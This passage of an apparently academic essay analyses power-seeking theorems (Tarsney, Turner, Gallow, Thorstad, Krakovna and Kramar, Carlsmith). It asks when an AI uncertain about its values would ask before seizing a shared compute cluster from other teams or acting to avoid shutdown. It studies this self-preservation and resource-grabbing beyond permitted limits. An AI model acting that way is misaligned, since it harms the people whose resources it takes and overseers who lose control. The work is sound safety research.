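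If outcomes also specify whether the AI took the cluster, each result splits in two (a checked answer with the cluster taken, a checked answer with the cluster left alone, and so on), which gives six outcomes. If the AI takes the cluster, every lottery it can reach gives all its probability to the "taken" outcomes. If it carries on without the cluster, every lottery gives all its probability to the others. The two sets share no lottery, so the set available with the cluster no longer includes the set available without it, however much better the cluster makes the AI at research. Leaving the cluster idle doesn't help, because the AI still cannot bring about an outcome in which it never took the cluster. Even absolute power is impossible on this description, because an agent that has seized power cannot bring about a history in which it did not.

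Permuted inclusion still holds. Swapping the labels "taken" and "left alone" makes the lotteries with the cluster include those without it again. By Proposition 3, a random agent is at least as likely to take the cluster as to leave it, but this claim is now about the balance between utility functions rather than every one of them.

Tarsney mostly leaves aversion to power-seeking for later work. He accepts that agents with such an aversion would rule out absolute convergence, but suggests that the weaker kinds may survive, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. That may be enough for predicting an unknown agent. But when an agent is itself uncertain between the two, they don't cancel out in the value of asking. Suppose taking the cluster gains 0.2 under most of the AI's hypotheses. One further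 hypothesis, with probability 0.2, subtracts 0.5 for taking it, which leaves a loss of 0.3. Another, also with probability 0.2, adds 0.5. The average gain is still 0.2, so an AI that could not ask would take the cluster. But asking is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, because it lets the AI avoid the loss under the first of these two hypotheses, which the second does nothing to reduce.

Preferences of this kind are ordinary. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that a maximising agent's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. Principals might gladly assign the cluster to the AI but object strongly if it assigned the cluster to itself. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,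 because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Finer descriptions can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Thorstad criticises theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which, like Tarsney's permuted relations, compare positions after relabelling. In the theorems' usual examples, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers very few options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

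Thorstad argues that a defender could accept this, but then people could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, counting states was a poor guide from the start to what the agent would do about shutdown.

The Dreamland objection does not apply to plain inclusion, since a thousand ways of counting sheep do not include a checked answer, but the objection about how the AI reached an outcome does. It is sensible to treat two outcomes as distinct whenever their values differ under any of the agent's value hypotheses. Under that rule, inclusion cannot show that an uncertain AI has no reason to ask unless we already know that how it gains power makes no difference under any of its hypotheses. A designer who describes outcomes only by their results has already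 assumed that it makes no difference, perhaps without noticing.

### Costs and the risk of failure

Gaining power in practice also rules out some ordinary outcomes. The US presidency brings more control over resources than almost any other position. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out in *Robustness and Resource Control* that the president can do many things other people cannot, but would struggle to play professional baseball or avoid media attention. They suggest that most people would accept an easy ten million dollars, while many would actively avoid becoming president.

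A small loss of this kind adds little to the value of asking. A risk of failure can add more, because hypotheses differ in how much risk the gain is worth. Suppose the attempt to take the cluster might fail and lead the principals to cancel the project, an outcome worth 0. If they want one particular result and the other two are worthless to them, the cluster raises the AI's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8, and the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of cancellation is below 25 per cent. If the other two results are worth 0.95 to them, the cluster raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, and the limit is about 1 per cent. (In both cases the AI knows which result they prefer by the time it has to aim for one.)

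With a 5 per cent chance of cancellation, the attempt is worth making under one hypothesis but not the other. If the two are equally likely, the AI would make the attempt if it could not ask, and asking first is worth about 0.02. The principals don't object to the AI having more power under either hypothesis, but under one of them they are nearly content with what they would get anyway, so the attempt is not worth the risk.

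Joe Carlsmith (2025) analyses this kind of choice in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He considers an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with ten million dollars. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught and how content she is with her job. The same four considerations apply to an AI that could seize power. Carlsmith thinks people can influence all four by shaping the AI's motivations and options.

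Most of these restraints fail if an AI can take over the world easily and by many different routes. It can ignore the risk of failure, and it can probably find a route it does not object to. Even a slight preference for having the power is then enough to favour taking over. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position if capabilities advanced very fast. He does not consider it obvious, because other capable AI systems would already exist. His reasoning supports Tarsney's view of near-absolute power, except where an AI objects to holding the power at all. A choice of routes helps only an AI that objects to particular methods, such as violence or deception.

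### Gains at other people's expense

One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent has the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it.

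Jacob Stavrianos formalized part of this idea in a 2021 research project that Alex Turner supervised. He defined a player's power as the best expected reward it could get given how the others play, averaged over its possible goals. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their power adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only when every player is responding to the others as well as possible. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, their combined power falls to the fixed total, and after that one player can gain power only if the other loses it. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards face no such limit, and that each could have as much power as if it controlled everyone's actions.

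An AI in an assistance game shares its reward with people, so it has no built-in reason to compete with them. But when it takes machines in the cluster, the other teams lose them. That loss counts against taking the machines only if at least one of the AI's hypotheses values the other teams' work or their control.

The loss can also matter to an AI that cares only about its own project, because it depends on its principals to supply data, fix faults and approve requests. If they would stop doing so once it had taken the cluster, it would lose some of the lotteries it has now. Taking the cluster would then give it more machines but not a larger set of lotteries, and leaving the cluster alone could be better even under a hypothesis on which only research results matter.

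## Power-seeking theorems read as claims about an agent's own uncertainty

Tarsney's comparisons between relabelled sets of lotteries resemble some earlier theorems. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most possible goals favour keeping options open. They had in mind an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal. An agent that doesn't know its own goal can use the same mathematics, but it will draw different conclusions because it has to consider how much it stands to gain under each possible goal and when it will find out which one is right.

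### States, policies and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives each time it is in that state. A policy specifies an action for every state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1.

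A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent can expect to be in each state, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. If γ is 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits to it. Any other policy also produces 10 visits in total, spread over more states. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. The agent's options in a state are therefore the visit distributions available from it, much as lotteries were the options for Tarsney.

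Turner and colleagues measure power by how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s under the same reward function, and E averages over a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

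Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the starting state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must come straight back, the starting state's POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

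### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If that distribution assigns probability 1 to only shutdown having any reward, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for claims that still hold when rewards are swapped among states.

In Turner's illustration, a robot can go one way and get a cherry, or go the other way and choose between an apple and a banana. Suppose the three fruits have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The cherry is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the robot should go for the pair. Whatever three numbers we start with, the pair contains a best fruit in at least two thirds of the arrangements.

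The orbit of a reward function is the set of all arrangements of its rewards across states. Formally, most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. An even split therefore counts as "most", although the theorems also give conditions under which strictly more arrangements must favour the larger set of options in some orbits. The same definition applies to distributions of reward functions, with the rewards rearranged across states in the same way.

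The main condition, which resembles Tarsney's permuted inclusion, is that the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Swapping the labels pairs every reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger, so those favouring the smaller set are never a majority. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the theorems compare the places where the agent can end up. Shutdown is a single place that the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it if the agent could settle in several other places. By the same reasoning, most reward functions over the end states of Pac-Man favour escaping the first ghost.

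"Most" here means most arrangements, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be much more likely than others to describe a real system, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Retargetable decision-makers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. The procedure is retargetable from option set A to option set B if rearranging any parameter that makes it choose A can make it choose B instead. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given parameter) has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour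 A.

For the fruits, n is 2, but n grows with the number of options that power makes available. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an explorer searches a temple for treasure, the player has five possible first moves. If an agent picks the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many arrangements favour one of the other four moves as favour going down. If it instead picks the best screen it could see after 1,000 steps, n is roughly the number of screens it can see only by leaving the first room, divided by the number it can see by staying. Turner and Tadepalli argue that this ratio is very large, because leaving allows many more combinations of rooms, points and items.

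The result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. It doesn't cover a procedure that always goes down, whatever its parameter, or DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli consider. They suspect that better training methods are easier to retarget, since a method is more useful if it can produce agents for many different tasks.

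They also warn that training an agent on a reward function doesn't necessarily make it try to maximise that function. An agent can use these results to reason about its own uncertainty only if it represents several possible goals and weighs them against each other, as the AI in the cluster example does.

### When the distribution is the agent's own

Suppose the robot gives each of the six fruit orders a probability of one sixth. An observer with the same beliefs would predict, at two-to-one odds, that the robot will go for the pair, but the robot's own best choice depends on what it expects to learn.

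If the robot expects to learn nothing, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result applies, and it should maximise the mean reward function. Each fruit has a mean utility of 5, so the robot has no reason to prefer one way to the other. Going for the pair is right under four of its six hypotheses, but those four differ on which fruit to take, so the robot would have to guess once it got there.

The same is true in any Markov decision process if the agent's beliefs are permutation-symmetric, meaning that they stay the same when any two states exchange rewards. Every state then has the same mean reward, m. Since every policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), every policy has the same expected value, m/(1 − γ). A Pac-Man with these beliefs would be indifferent between escaping the ghost and running into it, even though most of its hypotheses about reward favour survival.

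If one state has even a slightly higher mean reward than the rest, the tie is broken and the agent will go to that state if it can, whether or not getting there requires power. The orbit theorems then apply to the mean reward function as they would to any single known goal. They imply that most rearrangements of that function favour the larger set of options, but not that the function itself does.

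Now suppose the robot will learn what the fruits are worth after it has picked a direction but before it picks a fruit. Heading toward the cherry still has an expected utility of 5. Heading toward the pair yields 10 in four cases and 5 in the other two, or about 8.33 on average, so the robot heads toward the pair.

In general, an agent that will learn its reward function on arriving in a state s values getting there at

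E[V*(s)] = E[R(s)] + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s)

If every state has the same mean reward, the agent ranks its destinations exactly by POWER. When γ is 0.9 and each step yields at most 1, the state with a neighbour where the agent can stay is worth 9 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1.5 more than the state it cannot leave. So the prospect of learning its reward gives this agent its reason to seek power. Turner has also studied delayed specification games, in which an agent acts for a while before it learns its true reward.

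The agent must expect to learn equally well whichever state it reaches. If the AI's principals would stop talking to it once it had taken the cluster, it would have to guess what to do with the machines, and POWER would overestimate the value of taking them.

An agent that will learn its reward function later may also choose an action that is suboptimal under most of its current hypotheses. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, when the agent cares only about the long run. The second action is nevertheless optimal with probability 2/3. The agent can reach every worthwhile final outcome from the first state that it can reach from the second, so going to the first is a detour under most reward functions and gives access to something better under the rest. An uncertain agent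 would take the detour. Asking which action was right would save it at most a few steps, even though its hypotheses are split two to one.

### Turner's value of reward information

In his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) defines the value of reward information at a state as the average optimal value there minus the optimal value under the mean reward function:

E[V*(s) under R] − V*(s) under E[R]

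This is the value of perfect information again, with whole policies in place of single actions. Turner proves that it is never negative. An agent that has learned the true reward function can still follow the best policy for the mean reward function, and it can switch to a better policy if there is one.

Turner then asks when this value is small, and leaves the question open. Part of the answer follows from the definition. As with single actions, the value is zero exactly when one policy is optimal under every reward function the agent considers possible, except perhaps a set with probability zero.

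For permutation-symmetric beliefs there is an exact formula. The average optimal value is m + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s), and the value of acting on the mean is m/(1 − γ), so the difference is

γ/(1 − γ) × (POWER(s) − m)

Turner proves that if each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER is at least m, and equals m only where the agent has a single visit distribution and so no real choice. For an agent with this kind of uncertainty about its reward, information about its goal is worth more in a more powerful position. With uniform draws and a γ of 0.9, the information is worth nothing in a state the agent cannot leave, and 1.5 in the state where it can either stay or move to one neighbour and stay there. It is worth 3.6 in a state from which the agent can reach any of nine states in one step, including the current one, and stay there.

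Competence has a similar effect. Turner and colleagues also define POWER for agents that don't always find the best policy. In their example, an agent gradually learns its way around an environment with five places to end up. At first it moves at random whatever its reward function is, so it does no better than the mean reward and has no use for information about its goal. Once it can reach three of the places, its POWER is the average of the best of three draws, and once it can reach all five, the average of the best of five. With uniform draws, knowing its reward function would be worth 1/4 per step when it can reach three places and 1/3 when it can reach five.

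When beliefs are not symmetric, the value of reward information has an upper limit instead. If one policy has probability ε of not being optimal, and never falls short of the best by more than L, that value is at most εL. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, L can be as high as γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the limit can be higher for agents that discount the future less. For example, if ε is 0.01, the value of the information is at most 0.09 when γ is 0.9 and at most 0.99 when γ is 0.99.

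How much each state's reward varies across the hypotheses also limits the value of reward information. That value is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average, over reward functions, of the largest amount by which any state's reward exceeds that state's mean reward. So it is small if all the hypotheses give nearly the same rewards or if the agent discounts the future heavily. It is also small if nearly all the agent's probability is on hypotheses under which the same policy is optimal, and that policy loses little reward under the rest.

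### Asking before the choice and asking after it

These results imply that an AI with many options has a lot to gain from learning what people want. But Turner's value combines what the agent gains from knowing how to use power with what it gains from knowing whether to acquire it, so the results are less encouraging than they might seem.

For the robot choosing between fruits, knowing the utilities at the start is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If it goes for the pair first and learns the utilities afterward, it still gains 8.33 − 5 = 3.33. Only the remaining 1.67 depends on asking before it chooses a direction. If the robot is sure to get the answer later, and asking now would lose it more than 1.67, it would go for the pair without asking.

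One part can also grow while the other shrinks as the AI is able to gain more power. Suppose that leaving the computing cluster alone leads to one outcome, while taking it lets the AI choose among all the others, and that each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With n outcomes in total, the total value of the information is n/(n + 1) − 1/2. The part that depends on asking before taking the cluster is 1/(n(n + 1)), because the outcome lost by taking it is the best one with probability 1/n, and in that case its utility is higher than the next best by 1/(n + 1) on average.

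| Possible outcomes | Worth of learning the utilities at the start | Part that depends on asking before taking the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With a hundred outcomes instead of three, the AI has about twice as much reason to find out what people want, but only about a thousandth as much reason to find out before it takes the cluster.

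Turner and Tadepalli's theorem leads to a more general limit on the value of asking. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all the arrangements of one utility function, each equally likely, and there are n ways to retarget its best choice from the smaller set of options to the larger. The smaller set is then strictly better under at most one in n + 1 of the hypotheses. If the agent will learn which hypothesis is right after choosing a set, asking beforehand is worth at most L/(n + 1), where L is the difference between the best and worst utilities. For the fruits, this limit is 10/3.

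How close the value of asking comes to the limit depends on how many fruits are good under each hypothesis. If only one is good, with utilities of 10, 0 and 0, it is the cherry a third of the time, and missing it loses all 10 points. Asking before choosing a direction is then worth the full 3.33. If two are good, with utilities of 10, 10 and 0, the pair always contains at least one of them. All the hypotheses, not just most, then favour the pair or are indifferent, so asking before going for it gains nothing. The robot is still unsure which fruit to take, and would gain 3.33 by finding out.

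Asking beforehand also has limited value if the agent can undo its choice. Turner and colleagues prove that if each of two states is reachable from the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. A similar bound holds for each reward function separately, because an agent in the wrong state can move to the right one at the next step and so never loses more than the range of a single step's reward. If the AI could hand back the cluster straight away, leaving nobody worse off, asking first would be worth very little compared with the value of a long future. This argument fails if the principals mind that the AI took the cluster at all, because handing back the machines cannot undo that.

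An AI with permutation-symmetric beliefs also has no special reason to value leaving people's machines alone. It must consider that outcome no more likely to be the best than any of the other ninety-nine. Suppose it instead assigns a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that leaving the cluster alone is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and otherwise keeps its symmetric beliefs. It would still take the cluster if it could not ask, but asking first is now worth slightly more than 0.05, about five hundred times as much as before.

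## Whether realistic goals converge on acquiring power

The theorems of Turner and colleagues treat every rearrangement of an agent's values alike, as do Tarsney's results about relabelled sets of lotteries. Some critics accept this assumption for the sake of argument and find that random goals have very little in common. Others object that no real agent has random goals. The first criticism supports the hope that an uncertain AI will ask before acquiring power, because asking is useful to an AI whose hypotheses about values differ on whether power is worth acquiring. The second makes it harder to predict which hypotheses the AI will have.

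### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows. A desire function assigns a number to every world, meaning a full description of how things might turn out. That description includes what the agent did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world.

Gallow's first result is that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. A function can favour the first act just by giving a higher value to some worlds that the act makes more likely. Gallow treats this result as preliminary because it doesn't show which desires are more common. It also gives an uncertain AI no reason to ask unless the AI thinks that one of the opposing functions might be right.

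Gallow then supposes that the agent's desires are drawn at random. Every world has the same expected value, each world's actual value is as likely to exceed that by a given amount as to fall short by it, and the value of each world is independent of the others. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

If an AI's own uncertainty about values followed this distribution, it would have a very good reason to ask, because every act would have the same expected utility until it learned more. Suppose that taking the computing cluster and leaving it alone each lead to one known world, and that the values of worlds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Finding out which world is better is worth about 0.56.

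Gallow's result is compatible with Tarsney's proof that every utility function favours certain gains in power, because Gallow compares single acts and Tarsney compares sets of options. Take the AI that can aim for any of three results and succeed with probability 0.6, or 0.8 if it has the cluster. If it had to aim for a quick answer with or without the cluster, random desires would favour the cluster only half the time. The other half of the time, it would value a quick answer less than the average of the other two results, so a higher chance of producing one would leave it worse off. If the AI can choose its aim, it will pick the result it values most, and the cluster always makes that result more likely.

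The claim that the cluster is always better holds only if worlds differ in nothing but the result. If they also differ in whether the AI took the cluster, and the values of all six worlds are independent and normally distributed, the cluster is better only about 61 per cent of the time. Asking before taking it is then worth about 0.25, even if the AI will learn everything else about its values later.

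### The biases Gallow does find

Gallow agrees that later choices are attractive. In one example, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and it faces the same choice each day until only the last of ten prizes is left. Today's prize is better than any particular later one half the time. But an agent that waits can have the best of the later ones, so it waits nine times out of ten.

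Another bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome tends to have a more extreme expected utility, good or bad, than an act that could lead to many different worlds, so it is more often the best when there are three or more options. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have 38, 33 and 29 per cent chances of being best. There is also a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent can choose freely between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If the values of the three possible worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

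None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can stop and be safe, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. Removing people would not clearly give an agent more choices either, because other thinking agents tend to force decisions on it. The biases may also be small, just as people who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but are unlikely to pick either.

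### Similar worlds

Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are unrelated is hard to defend. Anyone who values a world with a checked answer will probably also value a world that differs from it by one misplaced comma. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but his rule that any two outcomes can swap utilities doesn't allow some outcomes to be more alike than others.

The bias towards later choices is weaker when the later options are similar. If the nine later prizes are nearly identical boxes of chocolates, then only about half the time is it better to wait than to take today's prize. Thorstad's Dreamland example, with its thousands of ways to count sheep, illustrates the same point.

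But similarity can also strengthen the agreement about power. Suppose the principals value one of the three results at 1 and the others at 0, and the AI will learn which one in time to aim for it. The cluster then adds 0.2 to expected utility. A second term, for how the AI acquired its machines, is as likely to favor taking the cluster as to count against it. This term is usually small if worlds with the same result have similar values. The table assumes it is normally distributed with a mean of zero.

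| Standard deviation of the added term | Probability that taking the cluster is worse | Worth of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.31 |

So the objection to Gallow helps the case for convergence if the two worlds are alike to the people concerned. A checked answer is the same whether the cluster that produced it was borrowed or stolen, but the two worlds may be very different to the teams that lost their machines.

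Turner later found that his own theorems depend just as much on how outcomes are described. When utility depends on what an agent observes, survival can have an overwhelming advantage over shutdown because it leads to many more possible histories. But the advantage disappears when utility can also depend on every action the agent takes and chance plays no part. A disabled agent in this model still chooses actions, though they no longer affect anything it sees, so shutdown allows as many histories as survival. Exactly as many rearrangements of any utility function then favour shutdown as favour survival.

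### Useful, worth pursuing and worth any price

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Writers on AI risk usually argue for the first claim, although they need the third.

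Gallow also separates the first claim from the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth, and the attempt might fail. One reply is that acquiring power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

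An AI that is uncertain about values has to work out whether taking extra machines would be right under each of its hypotheses. The machines may be useful under every hypothesis, but taking them may still be wrong under some because of the other effects of doing so. Asking first is worthless only if every hypothesis supports taking the machines after all the effects are counted.

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim either. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent carry out dangerous plans, but it doesn't explain why the agent would have them.

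Thorstad's most general objection is to rearranging values at all. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers, 18 make some crime the best choice, and a longer list of crimes would raise the proportion. But this makes him no more likely to commit a crime, because he could not easily have ended up with the rearranged values. He thinks the same could be true of an AI that learns its values reasonably well from reasonably good data.

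This objection also applies to an AI's own uncertainty about values. An AI has no reason to take a value hypothesis seriously just because it rearranges a plausible one. So the theorems don't show that most of the AI's hypotheses will favour acquiring power, and Gallow's symmetrical draws don't guarantee that any of them will oppose it.

Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will misread their instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Russell imagined a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best chatbot available, whether it would do this. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do with real access to machines. But the reply suggests that training on human writing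 exposes a system to moral objections to such plans, which is the least it would need to hold a dissenting hypothesis.

### Extreme and moderate resources

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. The natural definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be how likely the goal would be if the agent did nothing, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal. Yet it can, for instance when a job applicant is certain to be hired unless he pesters the committee.

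Sharadin therefore compares acts in pairs. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given the first act than given the second. Bostrom's claim then becomes several claims, depending on which acts are compared. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will seldom have only those two options. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones is a more worrying choice, but for many goals it makes success no more likely. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

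One reply to Sharadin's argument uses Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which can always spend more resources on checking its count. But the benefit of further checking soon becomes tiny, and even a slight drawback or risk outweighs it. Sharadin's argument is weaker against open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that pursuing extreme resources is different from having them, because the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways.

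An uncertain AI also needs paired comparisons, and it must distinguish goals that power merely doesn't help from goals that power harms. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.6 to an open-ended goal, under which extreme resources are worth 20 points more than moderate ones. It gives 0.3 to an easy goal, under which they are worth the same, and 0.1 to a modest goal, such as belonging to the middle class, under which extreme resources are worth 30 points less. If the AI couldn't ask which goal was right, it would pursue extreme resources. Asking is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, because the AI would avoid that loss if the modest goal were right. The easy goal adds nothing to this value, however probable it is. If the difficulty of the attempt takes one point off under every goal, extreme resources become worse under the easy goal too, and asking is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 3.4 points.

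### Goals that training might produce

Turner has become one of the sharpest critics of how people use his theorems. He now argues that reward in training is better understood as a signal that controls how strongly each experience changes a network than as something the trained network seeks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the theorems to support its case, but accepts his argument as a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained systems from optimal policies.

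Turner also rejects the step from "most possible goals have this property" to "training will probably produce a goal with this property". One of his examples is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would have predicted failure, yet the network learned to add. Turner considers such counting arguments irrelevant, including the theorems in two of his own papers. He still worries about AI systems that people deliberately turn into agents and set to work on large projects.

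*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to connect the theorems to training. It defines an agent's training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were both compatible with what the agent had learned to do. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

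Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown gives its reward once, while the agent can revisit certain other states. If shutdown is best under some training-compatible goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit creates a goal under which shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. The new goal is still training-compatible, because the swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or at least 99 per cent of them when n is 99.

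The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that it can't get back from the unfamiliar state to any state it saw in training. It would not apply if the agent had experienced shutdown during training, because exchanging the rewards could then make the goal incompatible with what the agent did. To predict what a trained agent will do, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any training-compatible goal. Turner's addition example counts against this assumption, because the function the network learned was not a random choice from those that fitted its data.

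An AI that treated the goals in this set as equally likely hypotheses about its own values would avoid shutdown without asking, unless asking had almost no downside. It would do so even if it didn't expect to learn more about its values. Since no reward is negative, a long series of average rewards is worth more than a single one.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect power-seeking that doesn't depend on a random draw. A system with harmful goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This explains how training could preserve such goals once a system had them, but it doesn't show that they would arise or be common.

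Carlsmith's argument about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on AIs having random goals either. In Thorstad's summary, it holds that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will then seek power over people on a scale that ends in catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than that most of them will. Tarsney similarly argues that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. He adds that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers may find it hard to be confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he thinks it's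 unclear whether they will be hard to align.

These are good replies to anyone who infers that AI is safe because the theorems are weak, but they do less to settle whether an uncertain AI would ask before acquiring power. Carlsmith's argument concerns the many systems that people may build, some of which could be dangerous even if most are not. Whether a given system asks depends on the hypotheses it holds about its own values. If a thousand AI systems had different goals and each was certain of its own, they would disagree about power, but none would have a reason to ask about its values.

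### Where an AI's hypotheses come from

An AI that is trying to find out what people want learns its hypotheses from what people write, say and do, and its designers decide which features of the world those hypotheses can depend on. It doesn't start from every possible goal, so neither Gallow's random draws nor the orbits of Turner and colleagues describe this process.

Human data could make the AI's hypotheses agree either for or against taking the cluster. Suppose the AI learns from research teams' requests for equipment. The teams want different results, but nearly all of them want more computing power, so the AI may conclude that taking the cluster is right under every hypothesis. If it also learns from their complaints about colleagues who took shared machines without permission, every hypothesis might count against taking the cluster without asking. In both cases, asking whether to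 take it would not change the AI's decision, but in the second the AI would leave the cluster alone.

The number of hypotheses is a poor guide to how much they disagree about a particular action. A designer could fit a thousand utility functions to records of which research results people preferred, and these might differ widely over speed, accuracy and breadth. But if they depended only on results, none would penalize the AI for how it obtained its machines, and in the example with three results, asking before taking the cluster would still have no value.

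## Acquiring options first and asking later

Like the robot choosing between fruits, an AI may also acquire options without asking when its hypotheses disagree about what is worth having, as long as it expects to find out later which hypothesis is right.

### An AI deciding whether to stay on

Suppose an AI can stay active, which keeps n outcomes open, or shut down, which leads to one other outcome. It knows nothing about how good any of them is, so it treats their utilities as independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so if n is 3, the AI assigns a probability of 1/4 to shutting down being the right choice.

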